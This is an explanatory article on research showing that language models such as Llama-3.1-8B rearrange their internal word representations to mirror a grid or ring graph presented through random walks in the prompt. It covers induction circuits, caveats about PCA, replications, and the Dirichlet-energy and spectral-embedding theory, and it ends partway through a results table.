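# How language models rearrange word representations to match a graph given in context

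## Background: words as vectors, graphs and random walks

A large language model represents each word it reads as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes its prediction of the next word from these vectors. The model learns in training to arrange the vectors so that words with related meanings usually lie close together. In December 2024, researchers at Harvard, NTT Research and the University of Michigan reported that a prompt can produce a different arrangement. In *ICLR* ("In-Context Learning of Representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of unrelated words whose order followed a hidden map. After enough words, the arrangement of the model's vectors came to mirror the map.

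This may mean that a model can build an internal map of a situation that exists only in its prompt, and then use the map to answer. The map may also be a by-product. A model could continue such a sequence fairly well by copying word pairs from earlier in the prompt, and this copying could leave a map-like pattern in the vectors that no later step of the computation uses. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of how the models work and how researchers study their internal computations.

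### How a transformer processes text

Current large language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. They read text as tokens, which can be words or pieces of words; in the experiments on hidden maps, every token is a whole common word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the architecture in terms that much later work has adopted. The model first looks up a fixed starting vector for each token. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then revises this vector, with each layer computing something from the current vector and adding the result to it. The residual stream at a token's position is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can write in separate directions without disturbing one another, and whatever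 one layer writes stays until another cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the current position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. The rest of the layer works on each position by itself. For a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the current vector. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the head adds

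hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

at position i. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ sum to one and depend on the text, while training fixes the matrix W. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two factors are separable: A settles where the head reads from, W settles what it carries over. A head can therefore select a position because of one piece of information stored there and copy a different one.

A word therefore has no single vector. "Apple" starts with the same vector at its first and fiftieth appearance in a prompt, but the attention heads add information from earlier in the prompt, so the vectors diverge across the layers. To get one vector for "apple" after a thousand words, researchers average the residual stream at one layer over the word's recent occurrences. This average is the mean word representation.

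None of this alters the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. One gives the model a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and scores it on a new case. The other, which the paper uses, measures how much better the model predicts as the prompt gets longer, by comparing its prediction error at the 500th token with that at the 50th. Experiments with hidden maps are closer to the second kind. The prompt is only a growing sequence, with no instructions or answered questions, and the variable of interest is the context length, the number of tokens read so far.

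### Graphs and random walks

The "map" in these experiments is a graph in the mathematical sense: a set of nodes, and edges that join some pairs of them. Two nodes with an edge between them are neighbours. In a ring every node has two neighbours and the edges form one closed loop. In a square grid the neighbours are the nodes directly above, below, left and right. Here is a small grid with words for nodes:

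| apple | sand | chair |
|---|---|---|
| river | clock | bird |
| milk | stone | lamp |

A random walk starts at a node and moves at each step to one of the current node's neighbours, each with equal probability. One walk on this grid is apple, sand, clock, bird, lamp, stone, clock, river, apple. The model receives only this sequence of words, not the grid. Graph tracing is the task of predicting a valid next node from such a sequence. After the final "apple", the valid next nodes are "sand" and "river".

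Each pair of consecutive words reveals one edge. The eight steps above reveal eight of the grid's twelve edges and never reach "chair" or "milk", so a short walk leaves much of the graph unknown. In a long walk, each word appears in proportion to its number of neighbours, so "clock", which has four, appears about twice as often as "apple", which has two.

A graph also determines the distance between words that never appear side by side in a walk. "Sand" and "stone" can never follow each other, but they are only two steps apart, through "clock", while "apple" and "lamp" are four steps apart. A list of observed pairs is enough to name a valid next word, but placing "sand" nearer to "stone" than "apple" is to "lamp" requires combining those pairs. A grid-shaped arrangement of vectors therefore seems to reflect more than a list of pairs.

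### Prediction by copying

The best-understood mechanism for continuing a sequence like this one uses only pairs of adjacent tokens. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two layers of attention but in none of the one-layer models they examined. It requires two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies some information about each token into the next position. An induction head then attends to earlier positions where this copied information matches the current token, and raises the probability that the tokens at those positions come next. Together, the two heads form an induction circuit, which makes B more likely after A if B followed A earlier. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit makes "sat" more likely.

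The walk above ends with "apple". Its first word was also "apple" and its second was "sand", so the previous-token head has marked the second position with "apple". The induction head finds this mark and promotes "sand", which is a correct answer. It does not promote "river", even though the walk has just moved from "river" to "apple" and edges run both ways, because "apple" has not yet been followed by "river" in the walk. Likewise, two steps earlier, at the second "clock", the circuit would promote "bird", which followed the first "clock", but the walk went to "river".

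This weakness shrinks as the walk gets longer. The small grid has 24 ordered pairs of neighbours, and once all of them have occurred, a head that spreads its attention over every earlier successor of "apple" will favour only "sand" and "river". Induction heads in real models need not weigh all successors equally. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examined sequences in which a token can have many successors and described induction heads that adapt their attention to the context. When these heads were switched off (ablation), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy, whereas switching off an equal number of other heads did little harm.

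Researchers are less sure how much of in-context learning in general comes from induction circuits. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence for large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task that a set of examples illustrates, and concluded that function-vector heads drive performance on few-example tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that in three models, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on few-example tasks more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for the gain from a longer context. Graph tracing depends on that gain, so copying by induction heads is a serious candidate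 for how models do it, and researchers in 2026 pursued it as a simpler explanation of the December 2024 result.

### Principal components and what they hide

Researchers can't plot vectors with thousands of entries directly, so they project them onto two dimensions, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting each vector by its first two components gives a flat picture that keeps as much of the spread as any flat projection can.

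A PCA plot can leave out things the network computes, so a property's size in the plot is a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that had learned to output two properties of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). It got both right on new data. But the easy property accounted for over half of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the hard one for about 5%, and a plot of the top components showed only the easy one.

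PCA can also show structure that is not there. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) highlights the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA produces wave-like components from data that change smoothly over time or space, even when nothing in the underlying process oscillates. Plotted against one another, these components often form shapes that seem meaningful, so a tidy ring or arc is weak evidence of real structure on its own.

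Even an accurate plot doesn't show whether the network uses the structure. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a two-part standard that is common in neuroscience. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if an observer can reliably decode the information from it, and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the way one would predict from that information. A plot can help with the first condition, but testing the second requires an intervention.

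### Circles from training data

Before December 2024, the best-known example of geometry inside a language model was a circle formed by the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first tracked something like the overall intensity of the signal, so a plot of the first two would have shown it poorly.

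Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle to compute. They posed 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. They then moved each model's internal point for the starting day to another day's place on the circle, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the substituted day almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector did, which is good evidence that these models use the circle for weekday sums. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49, about what guessing among seven days would give, so a model can have the circle without it helping with these sums.

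Later work has made the circle look less continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the point about as far. Pushing a weekday's vector along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

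Why a ring at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to word counts in the training text. Let Pᵢⱼ be how often words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ how often each occurs at all. Word embedding models, simpler relatives of language models that learn only from such counts, arrange words according to the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are roughly

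Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

For the names of months, this quantity depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are in the year. A matrix with that symmetry has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors, and the slowest-varying sine and cosine put month m at the point (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), on a circle. The circle remained when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, because many other words also vary with the season and carry the same information.

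A random walk on a ring of words has a similar symmetry. In the long run, how often two words appear near each other depends only on the number of steps between them on the ring. However, these frequencies exist only in the prompt, so a model with fixed weights has to pick them up as it processes the text.

### Meaning as role, and maps in the brain

Park and colleagues based their task partly on conceptual role semantics, a theory in philosophy. According to this theory, a representation gets its meaning from the part it plays in a thinker's perception, reasoning and decisions. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives the example of "force", "mass" and "momentum" in Newtonian mechanics. Students learn these terms together by using them to solve problems, not from definitions in terms outside the group. A standard objection comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just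 like Earth except that its rivers hold a different chemical that looks and behaves like water. Thoughts about "water" play the same role in people's thinking on both planets, but are arguably about different substances. Some defenders reply that meaning has two components, an internal role and an external reference.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied the theory to language models and argued that any meaning they have must lie in how their internal states relate to one another. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes this conclusion and notes that the theory fits logical words such as "and" most naturally, since these refer to nothing in the world. "Apple" does refer to something, but in a random walk all that matters about it is which words may stand next to it, so the walk is a nearly pure case of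 giving an old word a new role. Block defines a state's role by its effects, including those it would have had in other circumstances. If a new arrangement of vectors made no difference to anything the model did, or would have done, it would be hard to call it a new meaning.

The other precedent comes from neuroscience. Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, showed 23 people sequences of pictured objects that followed a random walk on a hidden graph of twelve nodes. Participants only pressed a button to indicate which way each object faced, and none noticed any structure. The next day they lay in a brain scanner and saw seven of the objects in random order. The method relied on adaptation, in which a brain region responds less to an object if it has just responded to one with a similar neural code. In the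 entorhinal cortex, part of a system that also maps physical space, adaptation was weaker when more links separated the two objects on the graph. When the researchers turned the responses into distances and drew them on a plane, they recovered the graph, with a correlation of 0.65 between the drawn distances and the true ones. A weighted sum of future states, which measures how readily a walk leads from one object to the other, fit the responses better than straight-line distance did.

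That measure counts all the routes between two nodes and gives long routes less weight. If A is the table of neighbours, with a 1 for each pair that shares an edge and a 0 elsewhere, the entries of Aⁿ count the routes of n steps. Garvert and colleagues mainly used the sum I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …. In the word grid above, "clock" and "chair" are both two links from "apple", but two routes of that length lead to "clock" and only one to "chair", so "clock" gets exactly twice the score. The measure also predicted response times in a separate group of 26 people trained in the same way. On the second day, they responded more slowly when the preceding object was farther away by this measure, although the button task had nothing to do with the graph.

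Members of the same group have since found a neural map of graph positions that does not depend on which objects occupy them. Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, trained 23 people for three days on two graphs that had the same structure but placed the objects differently, and scanned them twice. The map held across both graphs and emerged in the medial prefrontal cortex in the second scan, at least a day after the first.

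## December 2024: grids and rings of words appear inside Llama

The project began when Core Francisco Park, the first author, found that Llama arranged the words of a made-up ring in a circle. Andrew Lee then suggested trying square grids, and Ekdeep Singh Lubana suggested hexagonal ones. Park, Lee and colleagues first reported the grids and rings in *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper. They also noted that the structure given in a prompt can form in directions that a word's old meaning does not use. Two more authors joined for the full paper, which Park and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in April 2025. Yongyi Yang worked out a theory of why the arrangements look as they do, and Martin Wattenberg suggested alternative hypotheses to make the experiments more robust.

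### The task

The authors' motivating example was a product launch. If a prompt announces a new product called "strawberry", a model should ideally stop treating the word as the name of a fruit. Graph tracing is a stripped-down version of this situation. Park and colleagues placed sixteen unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid, shown here with rows and columns swapped, which leaves every word's neighbours the same:

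| apple | house | box | rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | milk | sand | math |
| car | plane | sun | code |
| egg | opera | mango | phone |

All of these words almost certainly appeared in Llama's training data, so each already has a meaning unrelated to its place on the grid. The prompt is a sequence of words from a random walk over the grid, such as "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera". The plots for Llama-3.1-8B cover walks of up to 1,400 tokens.

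For the ring, they used the names of ten fruits and vegetables. They built the prompt from random pairs of neighbours, such as apple and banana, then orange and onion, then fig and carrot, rather than from a walk around the ring. The last word of one pair and the first word of the next usually do not share an edge, so about half of the transitions in the prompt carry no information about the ring. But random pairs cover the whole ring evenly from the start, whereas a walk can stay in one part of it for a long time. The third graph was a hexagonal lattice of 30 words, shaped like a honeycomb.

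### From activations to a picture

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. For each plot, Park and colleagues chose a layer and a context length and collected that layer's residual-stream vectors for the last 50 tokens, or for all tokens if there were fewer than 50. They averaged the vectors for each word, which gives sixteen means for the grid, and plotted the means along their first two principal components. PCA receives only these means and no information about the grid, so if words that are neighbours on the grid end up side by side in the plot, the cause must be the vectors or the averaging.

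A window of 50 tokens provides few vectors to average for some words. In a long walk on the four-by-four grid, a corner word such as "apple" fills about one position in 24, so it occurs about twice in 50 tokens and sometimes not at all. Park and colleagues therefore ran a batch of prompts, with one walk starting from each node of the graph. Every word then has at least one vector to average, even when the prompts are a single word long.

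For the grid, the batch has sixteen walks, whose windows hold 800 vectors in total. A corner word contributes about 33 of them and a central word such as "milk" about 67. The published plots therefore summarize sixteen walks over one grid, and a single walk may not look as tidy.

### What the plots show

At layer 26, the grid takes shape as the context grows from 200 to 400 to 1,400 tokens. Plots of every second layer show the clearest grids in the deeper layers. The hexagonal lattice also becomes visible in the plane.

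The ring shows most clearly how the words' original meanings lose influence. All ten words name foods, so training would lead Llama to represent some of them similarly, particularly apple and orange. These two lie fairly close together in layer 6. By layer 26 they are almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring, and the separation is clearer in longer prompts. Park and colleagues concluded that meanings learned in training still skew the arrangement in the early layers, but the deeper layers override them. With the days of the week, however, the first two principal components still showed the usual calendar circle, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

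The grid in the plots is not quite regular. Its central part is wide, while the outer rows and columns sit closer together. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each word. The four central words fill about a third of a long walk, and the four corner words fill a sixth. But the most visited words also have the most neighbours, so the plots can't be used to separate the effect of frequency from that of position. A theory published in July 2025 offered another explanation for the squeezed edges.

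### Scoring the next word

A layout would be of limited interest if the model could not also continue the walk. Park and colleagues scored this with what they call rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours of the current word. Suppose the walk has reached "milk", whose neighbours are "bird", "house", "plane" and "sand", and the model gives these probabilities for the next word:

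| Next word | Probability | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.30 | yes |
| sand | 0.25 | yes |
| plane | 0.20 | yes |
| house | 0.10 | yes |
| sun | 0.06 | no |
| everything else | 0.09 | no |

The rule-following accuracy at this position is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.85. This differs from accuracy in the everyday sense because there is no single right answer, and the score doesn't depend on which word the walk visits next.

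The score also doesn't reward complete knowledge of the graph. A model that gave 0.85 to "bird" and nothing to the other three neighbours would do equally well. A model that knew only which sixteen words occur and guessed evenly among them would score 4/16 at "milk" and 2/16 at "apple", or about 0.19 on average over the grid. Llama-3.1-8B reaches about 0.90 after roughly a thousand tokens, according to a reproduction in the blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Park and colleagues tracked this score alongside the Dirichlet energy, a measure of the layout that is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors.

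### Other models

Park and colleagues repeated the experiments on four more models: Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Google's Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. All four produced the three shapes, but the ring was harder to find. The plots of the grids and hexagonal lattices use each model's last layer, while the ring plots use layers 14, 10, 16 and 20, in the order listed above. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring lay in the second and third principal components instead of the first two.

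A plot is weaker evidence when one can choose which layer and components to show, especially since PCA tends to produce rings and arcs. But here the words also appear in the right order around the ring. Ten words can go around a circle in 181,440 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, so a search through a few dozen layers would be unlikely to find the right one by luck.

Independent researchers have reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B. The 2026 blog post reports it at layer 26, using the same sixteen words and walks of 1,400 tokens but averaging over the last 200 positions instead of 50. The blogger jackransome objected in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* that a fixed window averages a different number of occurrences for each word. The plots were more stable when jackransome averaged the last four occurrences of every word and left out words that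 had not yet appeared. This method needed only one walk, so the layout does not depend on pooling a batch of prompts. The blogger also found recognizable layouts for several new graphs, including one that looked like a three-dimensional shape flattened onto the plane.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found the layout in Gemma-2-2B with a 500-token walk on a graph of nine words. This is a less independent check, because Lubana was also an author of the original paper, which had already covered this model. The new contribution was to locate the layout within the vectors, using a trained tool that splits each vector into a part predictable from the earlier vectors in the prompt and a part that is new at the current token. The graph was clearly visible in the predictable part but only partly in the new part. Standard sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small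 number of active features without regard to the earlier text, also recovered it only partly. These results fit a structure that comes entirely from the context. However, the tool builds the predictable part as a weighted average over earlier tokens, so it may be especially good at showing structure that averaging itself brings out.

The broadest replication is by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They tested instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and another developer's 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. As with the ring, the input for the lines was random pairs of neighbours. They repeated the tests with many different assignments of words to places, to guard against a result that depends on one arrangement.

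They also replaced the visual judgement with a number, the distance correlation. For every pair of words, they measured the distance between the mean vectors in all dimensions and counted the steps between the words on the graph. They then computed how closely the two sets of distances agree. The comparison includes both direct neighbours and words that never appear next to each other, such as "apple" and "phone".

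The correlation generally rose with context length, though the rise was less orderly in some cases, such as the 25-word grid in the smallest Gemma-3. OLMo-2 learned the 16-word line quickly, but the layout collapsed much later in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues found that, averaged over two late layers, the layout was best at a context length of 150 for this line and 1,550 for the 25-word grid in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3. More context therefore does not always improve the layout, and layouts do not reliably form as quickly or remain as stable in one model as in another.

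*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, the most recent paper to use the task, supports only the behavioural half of the finding. It tested newly trained models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on three-by-three and four-by-four grids, with fresh words and walks in each of 200 trials. It measured rule-following accuracy but did not examine how the models arranged their vectors. The task is now common enough to serve as a general test of learning from context, but good scores don't establish that this arrangement matches the graph.

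### What the averages and the plane leave out

Park and colleagues concluded that language models "can flexibly manipulate their representations" to fit meanings given entirely in the prompt. They called the result in-context representations and suggested that longer prompts might give models new capabilities, including internal models of an environment that appears only in the prompt. But they warned that low-dimensional plots can mislead, and they described the link between the layout and the model's predictions as strong but incomplete, based on a preliminary causal test.

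Averaging hides a lot of variation. The 2026 blog post plotted the last 200 vectors of a walk one by one, in the same plane as the averages. The vectors for a given word formed separate clusters depending on which word had come before, and each cluster tended to lie between the average for the current word and the average for the previous one. The average for "milk" is therefore the middle of several clusters, one for each neighbour from which the walk can arrive. Each vector carries information about two adjacent words, which is much less than a map of all sixteen. The sixteen averages can form a grid even if no single vector contains one, and the post argued that the layout is a by-product of copying.

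Averaging over 50 tokens also hides whether a vector settled into place within five tokens or over all fifty. At context lengths below 50, the average includes vectors from the start of the prompt, when the model had seen almost none of the graph. Lepori and colleagues calculated their distance correlation from the same kind of windowed averages, so it doesn't remove these problems. It does provide a check on the other simplification, the restriction to two dimensions.

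Sixteen averages can differ in up to fifteen dimensions, but a plot shows only two. When apple and orange move to opposite sides of the ring on the plot, they may still be close in other dimensions. The plot is good evidence that the new arrangement has become the largest source of variation among the averages, but not that the old meaning is gone. In the weekday result, the calendar circle and the new ring exist in different components of the same vectors, which shows that the old meaning and the new arrangement can be present at once.

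PCA also computes a new plane for each plot, so two similar grids may lie in different parts of the vector space. jackransome compared the planes from ten repeats of the experiment. The planes were very similar when the same words kept the same places, barely aligned when the same words were rearranged, and almost unrelated when the words were new. Llama therefore seems to have no fixed directions for grid positions. Later layers use the same weights for every prompt, so they could not extract a word's coordinates in a standard way, although they might still use the similarity between two words' vectors.

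## The energy-minimization explanation

A plot can show that a layout has formed, but not how closely it matches the graph or why it formed. Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, a standard quantity in graph theory, to measure the match and to explain the layout. They hypothesized that the model searches for a low-energy arrangement of the words. The measure and the hypothesis need to be assessed separately, because the energy can fall even if no process is working to reduce it.

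### Measuring a layout

Let hᵢ be the mean word representation of word i, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The Dirichlet energy is

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

The zeros in A remove every pair of words that does not share an edge, so the energy is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours. These distances use all the dimensions of the vectors, unlike distances in a plot. Park and colleagues' sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each edge twice. The examples below count each edge once, which halves every energy but does not affect comparisons between them.

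Suppose four words form a ring in the order apple, sand, clock, bird, and back to apple, and their vectors lie at the corners of a square inscribed in a circle of radius 1. The squared distance is 2 between adjacent corners and 4 between opposite corners. The table compares the correct arrangement with one that swaps apple and sand.

| Pair | Neighbours on the ring? | Ring order | Apple and sand swapped |
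|---|---|---|---|
| apple, sand | yes | 2 | 2 |
| sand, clock | yes | 2 | 4 |
| clock, bird | yes | 2 | 2 |
| bird, apple | yes | 2 | 4 |
| apple, clock | no | 4 | 2 |
| sand, bird | no | 4 | 2 |
| **Sum over edges (energy)** | | **8** | **12** |
| **Sum over all pairs** | | **16** | **16** |

Both arrangements use the same four points, but the swap turns two of the edges into diagonals of the square, which raises the energy from 8 to 12.

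The raw energy also depends on scale. Halving the length of every vector would reduce the energy of the correct arrangement from 8 to 2 without changing the layout. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues used the same measure on a different task in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) and warned that changes in vector length can affect it. Lepori and colleagues avoid this by dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs. At any scale, the normalized energy is 8/16 = 0.5 for the ring order and 12/16 = 0.75 for the swapped one.

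Normalized values are comparable only within one graph. If words are assigned to points at random, the normalized energy averages the share of pairs that are neighbours. For the small ring, this chance level is 4 out of 6, or 0.67, so the swapped arrangement is worse than chance. On a four-by-four grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so chance is 0.2, while a perfectly even grid scores 0.0375. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology in Vision-Language Models*, Wang and Gao (2026) shuffle the vectors among the objects 1,000 times and divide the true energy by the average shuffled energy, so a value below 1 is better than chance.

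### Drawing a graph with eigenvectors

To find the arrangement with the lowest energy, it helps to write the energy as a matrix expression. The Laplacian of a graph is L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds each word's number of neighbours. For the four-word ring it is

| | apple | sand | clock | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **apple** | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **sand** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
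| **clock** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **bird** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Consider a single coordinate, which gives each word i one number xᵢ. For each edge, (xᵢ − xⱼ)² expands to xᵢ² + xⱼ² − 2xᵢxⱼ. Summed over all edges, xᵢ² appears once for every neighbour of word i, which is what D records, and the cross terms are what A records. Therefore

xᵀLx = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², with each edge counted once.

For vectors with many coordinates, the energy is the sum of this expression over the coordinates. Park and colleagues' definition counts each edge twice, so it gives 2xᵀLx. They leave out the 2 in their proof, and Wang and Gao cancel it with a factor of ½ in their definition. Neither choice affects which arrangement has the lowest energy.

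The energy is a sum of squares, so it can't be below zero, and it is exactly zero when all words have the same number. If the graph is connected, this is the only way to reach zero, because if two words had different numbers, some edge on the path between them would also join words with different numbers. So the lowest-energy arrangement puts every word at the same point, which is useless as a map of the graph.

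Koren (2005), in *Drawing Graphs by Eigenvectors*, uses the same quantity to produce a useful drawing, a method he traces to Hall in 1970. The drawing should have short edges, but its points should also spread out by the same amount along each axis, and the axes should be uncorrelated. The best first axis is then the pattern of numbers with the lowest energy among all patterns of a fixed length that sum to zero. The sum condition excludes the constant pattern. The second axis is the lowest-energy pattern that is also at right angles to the first.

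These patterns are eigenvectors of the Laplacian, meaning that multiplying one by L only rescales it by a number, its eigenvalue. For a pattern of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the energy. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 0, and the next two eigenvectors, which Park and colleagues call z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾, give the coordinates of the drawing, known as the spectral embedding of the graph.

For the four-word ring, z⁽²⁾ is proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0) and z⁽³⁾ to (0, 1, 0, −1), in the order apple, sand, clock, bird. Both have eigenvalue 2, and together they put the words at the corners of a square in ring order. The remaining eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), changes sign along every edge and has eigenvalue 4. Koren also shows that, for any centred coordinate, the sum of squared differences over all pairs is n times the sum of squares, where n is the number of nodes. The lowest possible normalized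 energy is therefore the smallest non-zero eigenvalue divided by n. For this ring it is 2/4 = 0.5, so no arrangement of the four words has lower normalized energy than the ring order.

The spectral embedding of a square grid is an unevenly spaced grid. For four columns, the first coordinate takes the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, up to a common factor, so the middle gap is 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. The edges are squeezed even though the calculation doesn't use how often a walk visits each word. Park and colleagues explained the squeeze in Llama's layout by visit frequency, but that can't be the whole explanation if the layout really is a spectral embedding. However, Yang, Tanaka and Hu observed in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) that Llama's layout is squeezed somewhat more than the spectral embedding.

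### The hypothesis and the theorem

Park and colleagues formally hypothesize that, at a given layer, the energy of the mean word representations decays as the context grows. This hypothesis concerns only a measured trend, which appears in all five of their models and, with some exceptions, in Lepori and colleagues' replication. Park and colleagues also offer a stronger, informal version about the mechanism, in which the model "internally runs an energy minimization process" to find the structure of its input.

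To connect falling energy to the PCA plots, Park and colleagues proved a theorem about arrangements that minimize the energy. Stack the mean word representations in a matrix H with one row per word. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of components,

H = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each uₖ is a pattern that assigns a number to every word, vₖ is the direction in the vector space along which the words vary in that pattern, and the singular value σₖ is the strength of that variation. The theorem considers all matrices whose largest singular value is at least ε₁, whose second largest is at least ε₂, and so on down to εₛ, with ε₁ > ε₂ > … > εₛ > 0. If H has the lowest energy of these matrices, then its first principal components are z⁽²⁾, z⁽³⁾ and so on, so a PCA plot of H is the spectral embedding.

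The proof has four steps, which Wang and Gao set out more fully in their own version of the theorem.

1. The directions vₖ are at right angles to one another, so the energy splits into separate parts: E(H) = Σ σₖ² E(uₖ).
2. None of these parts can be negative, so lowering a singular value never raises the energy. At the minimum, each of the first s singular values sits on its floor, and all later ones are zero.
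3. Only the patterns are left to choose. The component with the highest floor has the largest weight, so it should take the pattern with the lowest energy, and the next component the next-lowest. This makes u₁ constant, u₂ = z⁽²⁾ and u₃ = z⁽³⁾.
4. PCA subtracts the average vector before it looks for directions of variation. This removes the constant pattern, and z⁽²⁾ becomes the first principal component.

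The third step relies on a result that Ky Fan published in 1949: no set of k patterns at right angles to one another has a lower total energy than the first k eigenvectors. Suppose the floors are 3, 2 and 1, which gives weights of 9, 4 and 1. If a, b and c are the energies of the three patterns, the total can be rearranged as

9a + 4b + c = 5a + 3(a + b) + (a + b + c).

The eigenvectors minimize each bracket on the right, so they minimize the total. For the four-word ring, the minimum is 9·0 + 4·2 + 1·2 = 10. If the constant pattern came second instead of first, the total would be 9·2 + 4·0 + 1·2 = 20.

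The constant pattern takes up the first floor, so s floors yield only s − 1 principal components. Wang and Gao's version of the theorem states this correctly, but Park and colleagues' version gives s. A flat drawing needs two principal components, and therefore at least three floors.

### What the floors assume

Without the floors, minimizing the energy would make all sixteen vectors identical. The floors represent whatever keeps the words apart, and the theorem takes them as given. The theorem predicts the axes of the plot, but the plot's proportions depend on the floors. With floors of 3, 2 and 1, the four-word ring is twice as long in one direction as in the other. It comes out close to square only if the second and third floors are nearly equal.

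A more demanding assumption is that the floors set only how much the representations must vary, not which patterns the variation must follow. The minimizing matrix can drop every pattern the words had before the prompt, as long as it replaces them with equally strong ones that are smooth on the graph. A pretrained model may not be able to do this. In the weekday layout, the calendar circle stayed dominant, which does not match the layout the theorem describes.

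In Wang and Gao's work, training does minimize the energy. They fine-tuned two models that process images and text, adding the Dirichlet energy to the training loss as a penalty. The graph linked objects in a three-dimensional scene, with stronger links between closer objects, and the penalty applied to the objects' vectors in the middle layers. They argue that the ordinary language loss takes the place of the floors, because a network with collapsed vectors could no longer predict text. This protection has limits, since a stronger penalty can still hurt performance. On a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 29.3% to 35.6% with a moderate penalty but fell to 28.6% with one three times as strong.

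Graph tracing has no such penalty, since the hidden graph doesn't appear in any loss function. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) derives an eigenvector problem from the usual training objective, but only after replacing the objective with a quadratic upper bound and fixing the variance of the representations. The result also concerns the geometry that training creates, so it doesn't explain why a prompt would have a similar effect.

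### How well the layouts fit

Park and colleagues compared Llama's principal components with the spectral coordinates of each graph. They measured similarity by the absolute cosine, which is 1 if two patterns are identical up to scale and sign, and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Graph | First principal component and z⁽²⁾ | Second principal component and z⁽³⁾ |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
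| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

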